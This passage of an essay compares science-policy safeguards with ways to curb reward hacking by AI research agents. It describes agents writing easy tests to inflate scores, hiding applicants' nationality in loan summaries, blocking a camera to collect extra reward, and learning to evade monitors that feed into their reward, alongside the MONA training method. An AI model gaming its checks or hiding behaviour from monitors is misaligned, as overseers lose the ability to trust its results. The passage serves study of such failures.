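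Lotteries among grant applicants make sense if referees can recognise weak proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones. Many automatic scores have the same limitation, and with agents a lottery can also limit the damage from bugs. In the earlier example with 10,000 proposals, about ten triggered a bug and received the highest scores. If a developer drew one of the top 100 at random instead of taking the highest, they would have a 90% chance of avoiding the bug, and the average value of the chosen proposal would rise from zero to about 1.7.

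Lotteries are also easier to evaluate with agents. A reliable test would need thousands of projects, which grant programmes may never fund, but developers could run that many experiments if each were as small as those of Si and colleagues.

Weaker incentives work for people who care about the unrewarded parts of their job. A language model may have habits that resemble this care, such as checking its work, because it learned from people who did so. Stopping training early may preserve more of these habits. But developers can't weaken the incentive just by cutting the reward. The usual version of GRPO, the algorithm that Si and colleagues used, divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores. Halving every score halves both the distance and the spread, so the model learns the same thing.

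To weaken the incentive, developers have to train for fewer steps or penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Both methods leave the model closer to how it started, so it keeps more of its original faults. Developers also have to decide when to stop, and they can't rely on the rewarded score for this because it may keep rising after the research has stopped improving. They would need a separate measure, such as a test on new data, to see when further training no longer helps.

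| Safeguard | What makes it work among people | Does this hold for agents? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted counts | Better work earns enough extra credit to cover its cost | Rarely, since routine output is so cheap | Argued by analogy |
| Several measures | One trick can't raise them all | Yes, if developers choose measures that fail in different ways | Tested on agents |
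| Hidden tests | Nobody can see the test or prepare for it | Only with strict isolation and limited reuse | Tested on agents |
| Advance registration | The results don't exist when the plan is fixed | Only if developers lock the data or wait for a new model | Partly tested, mostly with prompts that people wrote |
| Replication | Different people repeat the work, and failure harms reputations | Only with different models or data, and a penalty in the reward | Argued by analogy |
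| Expert panels | Experts have time to judge the work | Only for a sample | Tested on agents as a check, in two cases |
| Long horizons | Able people work well without frequent checks | Partly, since long-term cheating also becomes possible | Tested on agents in a simple simulation |
| Random allocation | Judges can remove weak work but not rank the rest | Often | Argued by analogy |
| Weaker incentives | People care about unrewarded work | Doubtful, since training can change the habits this relies on | Argued by analogy |

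### When a check becomes part of the reward

Many of these safeguards need someone to check for cheating, and developers then have to decide how to use the result. Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of which cheat, and a monitor catches 90 of those. If the developers only count the cheats it catches, their count is fairly accurate, but training still rewards all 100. If they subtract a penalty for each cheat it catches, training discourages those 90 but still rewards the other 10. After more training, the monitor might catch nothing while the number of cheats it misses has grown from 10 to 200, and a developer who looked only at the monitor would think the problem had disappeared.

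Models sometimes learn to evade a monitor that affects their reward instead of giving up the behaviour it targets. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its success during training.

Leaving the check out of the reward isn't always better, because the score then keeps rewarding even the most obvious cheating. If developers can fix the flaw in the task itself, cheating no longer raises the score, and the model has no monitor to evade. If they can't, they could use one check in training and keep a second one out of it. The second check should use different evidence, such as new data or a sample of papers that people have read closely, or it may miss the same cases as the first.

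The second check can also lose its independence. Suppose it misses one cheating model in ten and never fails an honest one, and developers discard any model that fails and train another until one passes. If half of all training runs produce a cheating model, about 9% of the models that pass will cheat. That share rises to 47% if nine in ten runs produce one. This weakens the check much less than using it in every training step, because the developers select among a few finished models rather than thousands of proposals. But a pass is weaker evidence of honesty each time they have to start again, so they should publish the number of failed runs along with the result.

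Governments would face the same problem if they funded universities by citations and asked panels to check a sample of papers. Universities would have little reason to prepare for the panels if the grades were used only to measure how well citations tracked quality, but once a poor grade reduced their funding, they would start tailoring papers to the panels too.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

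Most of the safeguards so far try to make a result harder to fake. Farquhar and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proposed a method in which the eventual result doesn't affect the reward for earlier steps at all. They call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in what each step can earn:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

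MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be

Suppose an agent first chooses a test for a new method and then develops the method. An easy test and a demanding one both earn 0.9 for being correctly written. The method will later score 1.0 on the easy test and 0.6 on the demanding one. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so the easy test earns 1.9 and the demanding one 1.5, and the agent learns to choose easy tests. Under MONA, the later score doesn't influence the choice of test. If the overseer gives the demanding test even slightly more credit for being informative, the agent learns to choose it, whether or not the overseer knows that easy tests are a way of cheating.

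One experiment by Farquhar and colleagues resembled this example. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote better programs.

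In the second experiment, an agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its own summary. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent never mentioned nationality in its summaries, but it described the same finances more harshly for some nationalities and based its decisions on those descriptions. With MONA, the agent did about as well as it could without knowing the applicant's nationality.

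The third experiment used the simulated world in which longer horizons led to more cheating. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the task. It can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box for another reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using data released by Farquhar and colleagues, that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training, but with MONA it never cheated and did what the researchers intended 99.9% of the time.

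That near-perfect result depended on an ideal overseer, which had access to the value of every move. Heath replaced it with an overseer that learned from examples. The agent still never cheated, but in the best run it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent may have had too little practice, because this was a small pilot with at most about 3,000 training steps, versus about a million in the original. Still, the pilot shows that zero cheating means little if the agent hardly does anything.

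MONA protects against cheating only as long as the overseer judges each step without seeing what it leads to. In a version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based approval of the summary on the copy's success. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its summaries. An overseer of research agents could reward an experiment because its design would settle an important question, much as referees approve a registered report, or because it gave a significant result. Rewarding significant results would give the agent a reason to set up studies that produce them.

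If training ignores outcomes, the agent can't learn a strategy whose value only the outcome reveals. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a famous move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have difficulty finding such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They intend the method for future agents whose cheating people may be unable to recognise, and don't recommend it for current systems.

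In research, unexpected strategies are often the most valuable. Expert panels can undervalue unusual proposals, and MONA would build a similar bias into the agent's training. An overseer could get better at judging unusual ideas by studying how earlier ones turned out. But if it learned from the agent's own results, those results would gradually influence the reward again.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. An agent that proposes one idea at a time can still make the idea sound better than it is. Tong and colleagues trained their model on predicted citations, so a judge rewarded each idea before anyone had tried it, and the winning abstracts could include invented results. Farquhar and colleagues recommend breaking work into steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. For a research agent, that could mean separate approval for the question, the test,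 the analysis plan and the final report.

### Whether experimental results are closer to the truth

A critic could reject the comparison with science policy because citations depend on what other people think of a paper, and an author's friends can supply them. A language model's error on new text doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and other laboratories can repeat the measurement. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. On this view, the history of publication counts and citation clubs explains how academics respond to one another, but has little to do with agents that have to produce a working method.

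For some tasks, the critic is largely right. If an engineer wants the fastest program for a particular processor, and the test measures speed and correctness on that processor, the score measures almost exactly what the engineer wants. The engineer still has to worry about bugs in the test, but not about whether speed is the right thing to measure.

Most experimental scores accurately measure something narrower than what researchers want to know. In Anthropic's second study, agents found a method that succeeded on one benchmark and failed on another. Both measurements could be correct, but the researchers wanted a method that made models safer in general. Similarly, the short training runs of Si and colleagues may not show which method would be best after a month of training.

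Real data don't prevent unreliable findings if somebody selects the most favourable results. Unreliable findings in psychology also came from experiments, and an agent can run far more experiments than any laboratory, so there are more results to select from.

Even a perfectly accurate score doesn't measure whether a question is worth asking. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if the theorem is trivial. The model that Si and colleagues trained settled on two simple ideas, and measuring the error more precisely would not have given it a greater incentive to try others.

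The critic's argument is strongest where researchers can show that a high score holds up when conditions change. Developers can test this at modest cost by comparing the best methods with some average ones from the same run, using data, models and time limits not used in the scoring. If the best methods lose most of their lead, the scoring has favored something that matters only in the original experiment.
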